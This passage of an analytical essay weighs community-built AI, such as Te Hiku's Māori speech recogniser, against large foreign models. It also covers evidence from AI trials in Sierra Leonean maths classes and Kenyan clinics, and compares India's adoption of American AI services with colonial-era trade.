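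Whisper made about nine times as many errors in te reo as in English on the same kind of test. Some of the Māori errors may come from FLEURS itself, because it penalises a recogniser for correctly transcribing a reader who misread the sentence. Te Hiku's own model got worse on FLEURS as it got better at transcribing elders. But Te Hiku designed its test around the kind of speech it cares about, which probably helps its model. These problems don't easily explain a gap as large as that between 10 and 38.5 percent, but the gap isn't an exact measure of how much better Te Hiku's system is.

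Whisper can also produce fluent sentences that nobody said, which older recognisers did not do. In *BlasBench* (2026), a test for Irish, Whisper turned an Irish greeting into a Welsh sentence thanking people for watching a video, and turned a request to help the team into "to a coward", repeated many times. Because added words count as errors, word error rates can exceed 100 percent. Such mistakes could harm a community archive more than gaps would, since a reader who does not know the language might believe them.

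### Projects beyond New Zealand

Gebru and Hao both see Te Hiku as a model for other countries. Gebru argues that engineers normally build a tool for a defined purpose, and that a system meant to do everything is harder to test and make safe. She wants small language organisations to share data among themselves and offer customers a single service. Her institute is building a computing cluster for $400,000, and estimates that renting the same capacity from a cloud company would cost almost $2 million a year. On those figures, the cluster would pay for itself in about ten weeks if it were in constant use, not counting electricity and staff.

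Such organisations also have trouble raising money. After Meta announced a translation model for 200 languages in 2022, Gebru says, investors told small African language companies to close because Facebook had solved the problem. Customers told them to come back when they covered more languages, so a company that knows Ethiopian languages well would not win those customers by improving its work in those languages.

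African researchers have nevertheless produced a lot with modest budgets. Masakhane, a volunteer network founded in 2019, has built datasets and translation systems for dozens of languages. Some of its members worked on African Next Voices, which in 2025 released about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The Gates Foundation gave $2.2 million, about $240 per hour of speech. In 2024 Lelapa AI, a Johannesburg company, released InkubaLM, a language model with only 400 million parameters that covers five African languages. The next year, entrants in a competition run by Lelapa made the model up to 75 percent smaller, which matters to people with cheap phones and expensive mobile data. InkubaLM can help with narrow tasks such as judging whether a message is positive or negative, but it can't replace a general chatbot.

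Latam-GPT is a public model for Latin America. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence led its development with institutions across the region, and released it in February 2026 after spending about $550,000. It works mainly in Spanish and Portuguese, and its developers plan to add Indigenous languages. They want it to cover the region's history and institutions better than American models do, and have never claimed that it would compete with ChatGPT.

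Latam-GPT's small budget is a little misleading, because its developers started from Llama 3.1, which Meta lets people download and adapt. Meta reported that training the 70-billion-parameter version took 7 million hours on NVIDIA chips. At $2 an hour, that would cost $14 million, or 25 times Latam-GPT's whole budget.

A speech recogniser for Cornish, a revived language that had no native speakers left by the nineteenth century, also started from a large company's model. *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary* (2025) describes how its developer used eight and a half minutes of dictionary clips to help match 39 hours of recordings to their text, then adapted Whisper with the result. The word error rate was 7.7 percent on similar recordings but 72.6 percent on an interview, probably because all 39 hours came from one speaker. Better engineering could not have supplied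 the variety of voices that Te Hiku got from its 2,500 volunteers.

### Does useful AI need extreme scale?

Hao argues that useful AI does not need Silicon Valley's enormous models. In *Data Rich*, she urges countries other than the United States and China to start from their own problems and build small, specialised systems to solve them. She told Hendrix that the race to build ever larger models began as a choice by OpenAI, which wanted to stay ahead of its rivals.

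For a defined task, she is right. The computing needed to train a model is roughly six operations for each parameter and each step of input. Suppose Te Hiku's model splits a second of speech into 12.5 steps, and that training went through 1,000 hours of speech 100 times:

$$6 \times (1.2 \times 10^{8}) \times (12.5 \times 3600 \times 1000 \times 100) \approx 3 \times 10^{18}$$

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That upper limit is about 30 million times the estimate for Te Hiku.

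Kaplan also wrote that most recent gains in what models can do came from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of training and running them. This gives Hao some support, since it suggests that bigger training runs did not produce most of the improvement. But a run just under Kaplan's limit would still be enormous, and he calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better methods. A community can benefit from those methods only if companies publish them or release models that use them.

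General models have also become much better at languages with little written material. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o answered about 60 percent of multiple-choice questions in Yoruba correctly in 2024, and GPT-5 answered about 80 percent correctly a year later. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers, but general models have also improved in te reo, which has far fewer. An extract from the IEEE Spectrum article, posted by Pam (2026), says that ChatGPT now answers questions fluently in the standard te reo that schools teach. No small Māori model can do that. If "useful" includes explaining a tax form or helping with chemistry homework in one's own language, somebody currently has to pay for a large model.

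Hao's claim therefore holds for transcription, pronunciation and many other defined tasks, but not for general assistants. The Cornish and Latin American projects also qualify it, since both were cheap largely because a big company had paid for the original training. Te Hiku depends less on such companies because it took software from NVIDIA but not a trained model.

### Cheap coverage and control

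People who favour large general models can reasonably say that most of the world's 7,000 languages will never get $15 million. In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a free speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, and reported that it got fewer than one character in ten wrong in 78 percent of them. With one character in ten wrong, about 41 percent of five-letter words would still contain a mistake if errors fell at random, though the actual share would be lower because real errors cluster. But for hundreds of these languages, the alternative was no recogniser.

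The study by Wong and colleagues shows that a free general model can help a small community. The researchers, who are members of New Zealand's Chinese community, used Whisper to transcribe almost 13 hours of interviews with elders who mixed English with Cantonese and Taishanese, a related variety. This took five hours, compared with an estimated 508 by hand. Whisper handled English well but turned a Taishanese "thank you" into "or Dear", so people still had to correct the parts that mattered most for preserving the language. Even so, the researchers got a draft of the rest without raising money or training a model.

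Separate projects may also fall behind. Te Hiku's published comparison dates from 2024, and general models have improved a lot since then. A broadcaster with a seven-year grant cannot easily match companies that release new models every few months. If its speech recogniser becomes noticeably worse than a free one, Māori speakers will probably use the free one, whatever they think of how the company trained it.

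Te Hiku replies that accuracy was never the only issue. According to Best of AI's summary of the post, Te Hiku experimented with adapting Whisper to te reo and New Zealand English and greatly reduced its errors, but said it would not deploy such a model. The people who control a model decide what it should be good at. Te Hiku chose to make its recogniser better at transcribing elders, and accepted slightly worse results for younger and bilingual speakers. A company that serves 100 languages has little reason to make that choice, because elders from the far north of New Zealand hardly affect its average score. Control also lets a community set the price, correct mistakes and refuse uses it dislikes.

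This is a good argument for communities having their own systems, but a weaker one for keeping their languages out of everyone else's. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a post on Hugging Face, where developers share models, mmitchell proposed retraining Whisper without te reo. That would respect the wishes of people who never agreed to the language's use, but it would take a free tool away from Māori who want one. Te Hiku represents five iwi and has the support of many volunteers, but it can't speak for everyone who uses the language.

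Asking permission would avoid much of this conflict, and large companies can afford to do it. For some of the languages in Omnilingual ASR, Meta worked with local organisations that recruited and paid native speakers to record themselves. This doesn't give speakers control over the finished model, but it shows that a company can ask permission and still cover many languages.

### The five tests

People volunteered to read phrases for Te Hiku, but those whose speech OpenAI copied had no chance to refuse, and most still cannot find out whether Whisper was trained on their speech. That is a serious failure of consent, though far less harmful than the treatment of children in the native schools, who faced punishment for using their own language.

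OpenAI took the recordings without asking or paying. It is less clear that most of the gain went elsewhere, because OpenAI gave Whisper away and small communities have used it for their own languages. But OpenAI also sells transcription and gains knowledge and reputation from the model, while the Māori speakers got a tool that worked badly in their language.

Te Hiku's approach has left Kaitāia, a town of about 6,000 people, with a digitised archive, working language tools and staff who know how to build them. The data is processed locally, as sugar was in Java's factories, but in Kaitāia local people chose to set up the processing and they control the result.

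Māori have had more success getting redress from the state than from OpenAI. The Waitangi Tribunal hears claims that the government has broken the treaty. In 1986 it found that the government had failed to protect te reo, and the language became official the next year. No equivalent body hears complaints about a foreign company's training data. A version of OpenAI's Whisper released in November 2023, after Te Hiku had objected, still recognises te reo.

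OpenAI took Māori speech without consent to train Whisper, but this was only partly extractive because anyone can use the result. OpenAI had no power over the speakers and could not stop Te Hiku from building something better, so the taking did not work in a colonial way. Its link to colonial rule is that British and New Zealand governments helped make fluent speakers scarce.

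## Sierra Leone and Kenya: AI in schools and clinics, and the case for fast deployment

Few communities can raise the money Te Hiku raised, so most schools and clinics in poor countries that use AI depend on a large foreign company's model. Researchers have measured the effects on pupils in Sierra Leone who practised maths with Google's Gemini, and on patients in Kenya whose clinics used an assistant built on an OpenAI model. The results bear on the argument that AI should be deployed quickly because poor countries would lose most from delay.

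### The arguments for speed

Advocates of fast deployment make three claims: delay leads to deaths and lost income, users gain more from a technology than its makers do, and keeping AI from poor countries is itself unjust. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, makes the claim about lives most bluntly. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he argues that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so slowing it down will kill people. He calls these deaths "a form of murder". A critic in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and noted that AI could also end lives. Few people would apply Andreessen's standard to medicines. Regulators hold back a new drug until trials show that it works, and some patients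 die waiting, but the same rule protects others from harmful drugs. Still, he is right that delay has victims, and they are easy to overlook because nobody knows who they are.

Andreessen bases his claim about users on an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value their technology creates. The other 98 percent goes to everyone else, mostly through lower prices. Andreessen concludes that innovation is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio".

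Nordhaus's figure is an average for American business in the second half of the twentieth century. It shows little about how the 98 percent is divided between countries, and people who cannot afford a computer get very little of it directly. It also doesn't settle whether the people who supplied the inputs got a fair deal. Andreessen replies that a sale happens only if both sides benefit. But neighbours whose wells run low are not party to the sale, and the case of the tug master who demanded £1,000 in a storm shows that even a willing buyer can get unfair terms.

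The claim about injustice is the most serious of the three. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, notes in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He writes that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the rich world and did little for the poor one. He guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of very powerful AI arriving. His "dream scenario" is 20 percent annual economic growth in developing countries, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years.

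The arithmetic works only at the slow end of that range:

$$2{,}000 \times 1.2^{5} \approx 5{,}000 \qquad 2{,}000 \times 1.2^{10} \approx 12{,}400$$

If the 20 percent refers to the whole economy, and the population grows by 2.5 percent a year, income per person would reach about $9,700 after ten years, still below China's current level of around $13,000. No large region has grown nearly that fast for a decade, and Amodei says it will not happen by default.

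His essay makes a better case for sharing AI than for speeding it up. He admits that automation could make it harder for poor countries to industrialise, and that corruption could waste much of the benefit. He also worries about people who opt out of AI. He would like to persuade them but thinks it wrong to force them. Critics of the industry would say that the freedom to opt out is a safeguard.

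The charge that it is unjust to withhold AI from poor countries is strongest when outsiders are the ones withholding it. In January 2025 the United States announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, including every country in Africa, but it dropped the rule in May. The charge does not apply when a Kenyan court stops a company from scanning irises, because a poor country is then making its own choice.

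Many African and Asian officials want faster access to AI. *Africa must seize AI now or be left behind* (Patel, 2026) reports that President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa urged the continent to adopt AI faster. India's government calls universal access a central priority, especially for the global South, according to the Permanent Mission of India to the UN. But officials often attach conditions that Andreessen does not. Ramaphosa's deputy, Paul Mashatile, said in November 2026 that Africans cannot just consume technology that others develop and train on data that does not reflect African lives (allAfrica, *Africa Urged to Build the Digital Future, Not Just Consume It*, 2026).

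Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, gave the most detailed version in February 2026, in a discussion transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026). Rwanda first looks for the uses with the largest benefits, then writes rules to fit each one. However, it already has a general data protection law, and Ingabire said it would not let a foreign company train a product on Rwandan data and "just leave us with an application". The company has to train Rwandans and develop the product with them. So a government can want to deploy AI quickly and still bargain hard over the terms.

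### Gemini in maths lessons

Sierra Leone began to abolish school fees in 2018, and enrolment rose sharply. Qualified teachers are still scarce, and fewer than two-thirds of pupils finish junior secondary school.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,763 pupils, aged 13 or older, in 48 maths classes at 12 schools in Port Loko District. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half of the classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly maths periods for eight weeks, a total of 12 hours. The teacher introduced a topic, pupils worked on it in pairs at a shared tablet or computer, and the class then discussed it. Gemini ran in Guided Learning mode, which mostly responds with questions and seldom gives the answer.

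Scores in the Gemini classes rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in the other classes, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be trivial or almost twice as large. Google and Fab AI equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in poorer countries. This implies that pupils in those countries typically gain only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year, which helps explain how an eight-week gain can equal more than a year of progress.

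Stronger pupils gained most. If *z* is a pupil's starting score, in standard deviations above the average, the estimated gain is roughly:

$$\text{gain} \approx 0.258 + 0.195\,z$$

A pupil who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while one who started one standard deviation below it gained about 0.06.

Google's charity, Google.org, and the Gates Foundation paid for the work, and a Google researcher led the writing of the report. That is a reason for caution, but the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and hired an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and score the tests. A bigger problem is that the comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so the result combines the effect of Gemini with the effects of new devices, work in pairs and novelty. Each school also had a full-time monitor who charged the tablets and fixed faults, and a national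 programme would have to pay for such monitors or manage without them.

Martin De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank found a similar gain in Nigeria, 0.31 standard deviations after six weeks of after-school lessons with a chatbot (*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, 2025). But their control group had no after-school lessons, so the extra teaching time probably accounts for some of the gain.

Such gains also depend on pupils using the tool. In Port Loko, teachers set aside lesson time for Gemini, and 69 percent of pupils in the chosen classes used it for at least the requested 12 hours. Google and Fab AI note that voluntary use of new educational tools often stays at around 5 percent. On this evidence, a ministry that gives pupils a chatbot without building lessons around it should not expect results like Port Loko's.

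### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. In Kenya, patients often see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and may have no senior colleague to ask. Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult for its clinical officers. As the officer types notes, the software removes the patient's name and other identifiers and sends the rest to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model checks the notes against instructions based on Kenyan guidelines. The screen shows green for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a serious one. The officer can ignore the advice.

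OpenAI partnered with Penda on the first large study, which covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed records and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors when officers had the tool. The researchers projected that it would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. However, a tool that improves an officer's notes can make care look better in the records even if the patient gets the same treatment.

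A later trial followed the patients themselves. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave the tool to 52 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and withheld it from 51 others. The officers saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants, who did not know which officers had the tool, telephoned the patients after three days and again after 14. A panel of Kenyan family doctors then decided which cases were treatment failures, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed more urgent care, or suffered a harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

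Treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2 percent) than in the control group (94 of 4,654, or 2.0 percent). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool. The direction probably changed because the groups were spread unevenly, with one clinic, Zimmerman, supplying 23 percent of the AI patients but only 9 percent of the control group. Even the adjusted difference could easily be due to chance. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, within a range from 13 fewer to one more.

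The tool did improve the care that officers documented. In the 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, the odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 70 percent higher with AI. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied.

Several things could explain why better notes did not produce clearly better health. About 98 percent of the patients avoided treatment failure anyway, so there was little to improve. Penda already audits its staff, and clinics with lower standards might gain more. Officers also often did not act on good advice. The panel rated 92 percent of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed only a fifth completely and ignored almost a quarter. The panel considered 72 percent of the officers' decisions about whether to follow an alert unjustified.

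The trial was also too small to detect rare benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri, who heard a whoosh in a baby's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have missed it without AI Consult. One story can't show how often this happens, but a few such cases in 10,000 visits would barely change the trial's averages, even if they mattered greatly to the families.

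The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH, a global health organisation based in Seattle, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice to develop the tool but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. These ties gave the researchers reason to hope for a success, which makes their report of no significant benefit more credible.

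### Business advice by WhatsApp

An earlier Kenyan trial tested AI's effect on people's incomes. Nicholas Otis and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave some of 640 small business owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial improved by roughly 15 percent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse.

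This early result came from a 2023 model. Today's models give better advice, but that may not be enough. The researchers later suggested that weaker owners tended to act on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices, while stronger ones chose suggestions that suited their business. The maths pupils in Sierra Leone differed in a similar way, although the weaker ones did not end up worse off. If AI mostly helps people who are already doing well, it could raise a poor country's average income while widening the gaps within it.

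### What a year's delay would cost

The clinic trial allows a rough test of the claim that delay costs lives. Suppose that a country has 50 million clinic visits a year for acute illness, that a share *a* of those visits would use a tool like Penda's, that the tool prevents *e* treatment failures per visit, and that a new rule delays it by *t* years. The number of failures that the delay leaves unprevented is:

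$$F = 50{,}000{,}000 \times a \times e \times t$$

If we assume 10 percent adoption, a one-year delay and the trial's best estimate of five failures per 1,000, *F* is 25,000. This figure changes a great deal with the assumptions. In the table, a negative value means the delay would prevent failures.

| Effect of the tool per 1,000 patients | 1% of visits | 10% of visits | 50% of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
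| 13 fewer failures | 6,500 | 65,000 | 325,000 |
| 5 fewer failures | 2,500 | 25,000 | 125,000 |
| 1 more failure | −500 | −5,000 | −25,000 |

The 25,000 are treatment failures, meaning people who stay ill or need emergency care, and not deaths. In the trial, 14 patients in the AI group died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the control group. That difference is consistent with anything from a large fall in the odds of death or hospital admission to a near doubling. These data can't give an estimate of lives lost, so they don't support an accusation of murder. But 25,000 treatment failures would still be a real harm, and anyone who proposes a year's delay should be able to name a benefit that outweighs it.

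Adoption matters as much as speed. At 1 percent adoption, a year's delay means 2,500 failures that AI would have prevented. Raising adoption from 1 to 10 percent would prevent another 22,500 every year. The model costs only 4 cents a patient, or about $8 for each failure prevented, so price is not the main obstacle. A clinic with paper records cannot use AI Consult. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion* (2026) reports that Indonesia's vice minister for communications, Nizar Patria, gave the world six out of ten for AI infrastructure because of digital gaps in poorer countries.

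Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on how people use the time. Suppose that a clinic would use the tool for *H* years, and that a year of testing first would raise its effect from *e* to *e′*. If adoption is the same either way, testing prevents more failures overall when:

$$e'(H-1) > eH, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{e'}{e} > \frac{H}{H-1}$$

Over ten years, the tool has to become only 11 percent more effective to make up for the lost year. Better training might achieve that, since officers ignored so much good advice. But if a newer tool will replace this one after three years, it would have to become 50 percent more effective. Rapid progress in AI therefore makes long tests harder to justify, which supports the advocates' case. A trial can also run while clinics use the tool, as Penda's did.

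Regulation did not delay Penda much. The researchers got approval from an ethics committee, two counties and a national research commission, and Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its responsibilities.

### Railways in British India

If the benefits turn out to be large, they would be a reason to use AI. But they would not show that companies obtained its inputs fairly, just as the useful things colonial powers built do not show that their extraction was fair.

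British India acquired some 67,000 kilometres of railway between 1853 and 1930. In *Railroads of the Raj* (2018), the economist Dave Donaldson measured the effect. He used salt prices to estimate transport costs. Each kind of salt came from only one place, so the difference between its price there and in a distant district reflected the cost of moving it. Railways reduced that cost, and when one reached a district, real income from farming rose by about 16 percent. Lines that the government planned but never built had no such effect, so it is unlikely that officials had simply chosen districts that were about to grow.

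Few people would conclude from the railways that British rule was just. The government guaranteed British investors a return of around 5 percent and made Indian taxpayers cover any shortfall, and Indians had almost no say. The railways also helped the army control the country. India did not need a foreign ruler to get them, since Japan, which had not been colonised, opened its first line in 1872 with British engineers and a loan from London. The right baseline here is Butt's, which is what people would have received if the two sides had dealt with each other by consent. By that standard, Britain can claim credit for the railways only to the extent that an independent India would have built fewer or worse ones.

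In February 2016, India's telecoms regulator blocked Facebook's Free Basics programme. Andreessen, then on Facebook's board, wrote on Twitter that "anti-colonialism has been economically catastrophic for the Indian people for decades". He deleted the post and apologised. Free Basics might well have helped some people who had no other internet access. But Indian officials were free to weigh that benefit against the risk of letting one company choose which sites poor people could see, and to reject the programme, whereas Indians under British rule could not reject a railway.

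Advocates can fairly object that nobody rules Sierra Leone or Kenya from abroad today. If parents agree to let a child use Gemini and the child learns more maths, that is most of what is needed to justify the lesson. The railway comparison applies only when someone uses that child's progress to excuse harm to someone else. A better maths score in Port Loko does not help a man in Nairobi who became ill from reading descriptions of child abuse, even if his work made chatbots fit for a classroom. If the benefits are as large as advocates say, AI companies can afford to compensate him.

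### Using today's models and building larger ones

The trials are mainly evidence about using AI, but Andreessen treats using it and building more of it as one cause. Penda's tool and Gemini in Port Loko would still work if every company stopped training larger models tomorrow. The benefits of existing models therefore do not justify unlimited growth in chips, data centres and mines to build new ones.

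Advocates can fairly reply that past growth made today's cheap models possible. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 for every million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $60 for every million the model produced. By 2025 it charged $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, a better model. The 4 cents that Penda spent on each patient would have been 24 to 48 cents at 2023 prices. AI Consult reduced spending on antibiotics by about 15 cents a patient, which more than covered the cost of the model in 2025 but would not have done so two years earlier. Freezing AI development in 2023 to protect the poor would have left Kenyan clinics with a worse and more expensive tool.

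That history doesn't prove that the next round of growth will help clinics as much. Four cents is already little compared with the average of $3.71 that patients in the AI group spent on antibiotics, so an even cheaper model would save them almost nothing. A more capable model might help more. OpenAI reports that scores on HealthBench, its test of medical conversations, doubled between GPT-4o and the later model o3. But if officers don't fully use most of the good advice they get today, better advice will solve only part of the problem.

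The companies' own researchers make similar points. OpenAI writes of a "model-implementation gap" between what models can do and how people use them. Google and Fab AI warn that larger gains for pupils who start behind "will not come for free from improving AI capabilities", and will need deliberate work on teaching methods. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue more generally in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that AI will be transformative and its capabilities will probably keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. On their view, a country that wants the benefits sooner should concentrate on reforming its institutions.

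The best argument for building larger models is scientific discovery. Amodei hopes that AI will speed up work on treatments such as a malaria vaccine that people need only once. Training more clinical officers would not produce such a vaccine, and it might save more African lives than all the chatbots in clinics. Anyone proposing to stop frontier research altogether would have to weigh the possible loss of such treatments.

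Few of the limits critics ask for would stop deployment. Doubling the labellers' take-home pay in Nairobi would have cost OpenAI at most about $32,000. Asking before copying people's speech, or studying an aquifer before drilling into it, takes time and money but doesn't require switching off a tutor or abandoning a vaccine. The harm of delay counts against a particular limit only to the extent that the limit causes delay, though advocates often cite it against limits in general.

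### The five tests

People could refuse in both trials. Parents in Port Loko had to consent before a child took part, and 322 patients at Penda declined to join. Penda's clinical officers could ignore the model and often did. People may have less choice in routine use, when no ethics committee requires a clinic to ask for consent.

Nothing suggests that anyone took data unfairly. With consent for the study, Google recorded the pupils' conversations with Gemini and removed identifying details before analysing them. Future contracts may be less fair. Okolo (2026) warns in *Reframing Impact* that AI companies want data from poorer countries to improve their models, and may write access to it into contracts that governments lack the expertise to understand.

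Patients and pupils kept much of the gain. OpenAI charged less per patient than was saved on antibiotics, which supports Andreessen's claim about users in this one case. But users' gains are different from a share in the industry. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns* that the African Development Bank says Africa is getting only limited benefits from the worldwide boom in AI investment. Advocates of fast deployment could also point to jobs in data labelling, though these have been insecure.

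The Kenyan project has brought more lasting local benefits than the one in Sierra Leone. Penda helped to design the software around the model, published its instructions to the model and could replace GPT-4o with a competitor's product. Kenyan researchers led the trial and learned how to evaluate such tools. The project comes fairly close to what Ingabire demands of foreign companies in Rwanda. In Sierra Leone, teachers said Gemini had shown them new ways to explain familiar topics, which they can keep using without it. In both countries, people who rely on AI risk losing existing skills.

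Redress is the weakest point. Kenya's regulator does not oversee AI Consult, so no public body has to check the tool before other clinics adopt it, although a patient could still complain about the clinic. The schools in Port Loko depended on Google, which replaced the model behind Gemini on 18 November, six weeks into the trial, under its ordinary update schedule. The new version may have been better, but a ministry that builds its maths lessons on Gemini would have little say if Google changed it for the worse, raised the price or withdrew it.

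Neither project worked in a colonial way. Both gave local people something useful on terms they could refuse, so neither was extractive. The maths gains were promising but went mainly to stronger pupils. The clinic tool was cheap and safe, but it had no proven effect on health. These results are a good reason to use AI in schools and clinics while measuring its effects, but a weak reason to lift limits on how companies obtain what they need to build it.

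## India: fast adoption, foreign suppliers and public computing

The trials in Kenya and Sierra Leone each gave AI to a limited group of people. In India, more than 100 million people were using ChatGPT every week by February 2026, and the government wants AI to spread further. India was Britain's largest colony, and critics of India's reliance on American AI companies compare it to the colonial cotton trade, in which India exported raw cotton and bought back the cloth.

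### The "drain" and the cotton trade

For its first century and a half, the East India Company paid for Indian cloth mainly with silver, much of it from Spanish America. In 1765, after a military defeat, the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal. It then used part of the taxes to buy the goods it shipped to London, so Bengalis were in effect paying for their own exports.

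Dadabhai Naoroji, a Bombay scholar and merchant who later sat in the British Parliament, called such transfers a "drain" of wealth. In 1867 he estimated that nearly a quarter of the revenue raised in India went to England. By then the Crown had replaced the Company, and Indian taxpayers were covering British officials' pensions, interest on debt held in London and the costs of the India Office there. The money moved through trade. A British merchant who wanted Indian cotton could pay pounds to the India Office and receive a bill, which the government in India cashed in rupees from its tax revenue. The merchant paid the seller with those rupees, so Indian taxes funded the purchase and the pounds stayed in Britain.

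Historians agree that these payments left India, but dispute how much it got in return. If *P* is what India paid and *V* is the value of what it received, the drain is:

$$D = P - V$$

The economist Utsa Patnaik treats *V* as close to zero, and in 2018 put the total drain from 1765 to 1938 at about $45 trillion. Most of that is compound interest at 5 percent a year, which turns £1 taken in 1816 into about £17,000 by 2016. Tirthankar Roy, an economic historian, replies that much of *P* bought skills and capital that India lacked. Angus Maddison's lower estimate put the drain at about 1.5 percent of national income between 1921 and 1938, roughly a quarter of India's savings.

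Roy is right that *V* was more than zero, since independent Japan also paid for foreign experts. But an independent India would hardly have paid pensions to officials it had not chosen, or helped fund a British expedition to Abyssinia. So there was a drain, though probably much smaller than the most quoted figure suggests.

Historians also disagree about why India's cotton industry declined. Indian weavers supplied much of the world until British mills mechanised, and by the 1880s British cloth made up more than half of what Indians bought. David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson argued in 2008 that the decline began earlier, when the collapse of the Mughal Empire and repeated droughts raised food prices and therefore wages. Machines explain much of the rest of the decline. But in 1896 the colonial government taxed cloth from Indian mills at 3.5 percent, the same rate as the duty on imports,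 after British manufacturers complained about competition. An independent government could have protected its mills, as the United States did.

The textile trade was colonial because Indian taxes paid for British purchases and London set India's tariffs. Neither is true of AI today. The comparison is more useful as a warning about jobs. India's software and back-office workers most resemble the weavers. Their industry exports more than $220 billion of services a year, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026). If foreign AI replaced a tenth of those exports, India would lose more than $22 billion a year in export revenue.

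### Free subscriptions and what the companies get

In 2025 three American companies gave away AI subscriptions in India that they normally charge for. Open's *AI with Benefits* describes the offers.

| Subscription | Who could get it free | Free period | Usual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Go | Users in India who signed up | 12 months | ₹399 a month |
| Google AI Pro | Customers of the phone company Jio | 18 months | ₹1,950 a month |
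| Perplexity Pro | Customers of its rival Airtel | 12 months | $200 a year |

AI use in India rose quickly. The Star's *With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data* (2025) reported that ChatGPT had 73 million daily users in India that December, more than twice as many as in the United States. Gemini had 17 million, compared with 3 million in the United States. Khaleej Times reported that more than a third of Perplexity's daily users were in India, up from 7 percent a year earlier.

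India now has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) reports that the number has doubled since January, though OpenAI has not published a new total. If January's figure was close to February's 100 million, the total is now around 200 million.

The companies want paying customers, and analysts in the BBC's *Why tech giants are offering premium AI tools to millions of Indians* warned against mistaking the offers for generosity. The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended in November 2026. The plan renews at ₹399 a month, a little over $4, unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). OpenAI has also begun showing advertisements to Indians on its Free and Go plans, as Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*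 reported in August. The company says advertisers cannot see people's chats.

The companies can also learn from the chats. OpenAI may train its models on conversations from personal accounts unless the user turns this off. It excludes business customers' data unless they agree to share it. Google may use Gemini chats in a similar way, and human reviewers read some of them. Most people never change a default setting, so this is weak consent, though the Māori speakers had even less say when OpenAI copied their recordings. Indian use also affects the product. In Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026), OpenAI's applications chief says the company is building Hindi voices.

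The payments are still tiny compared with the colonial drain. India's economy is worth roughly $4 trillion a year, so a drain of 1.5 percent would be $60 billion. A year of ChatGPT Go costs about $50, so 1.2 billion Indians would have to subscribe to send that much abroad. Subscribers also get something they chose to buy, so *V* is far from zero. Businesses will probably pay much more than individuals, but even very large payments for AI would not be a drain in Naoroji's sense if what they bought was worth the price.

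### Hao's objection to "data rich"

Governments and companies often describe poor countries as "data rich", which implies that data can get them a place in the AI industry. Hao objects to the phrase in *Data Rich*, an interview published by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, before India's AI summit. She argues that countries without much capital offer the people, minerals and data they have, while richer countries build the products, become more powerful and then set the terms for everyone else. Hao sympathises with governments that make this choice, because colonialism is one reason they have so little else to offer.

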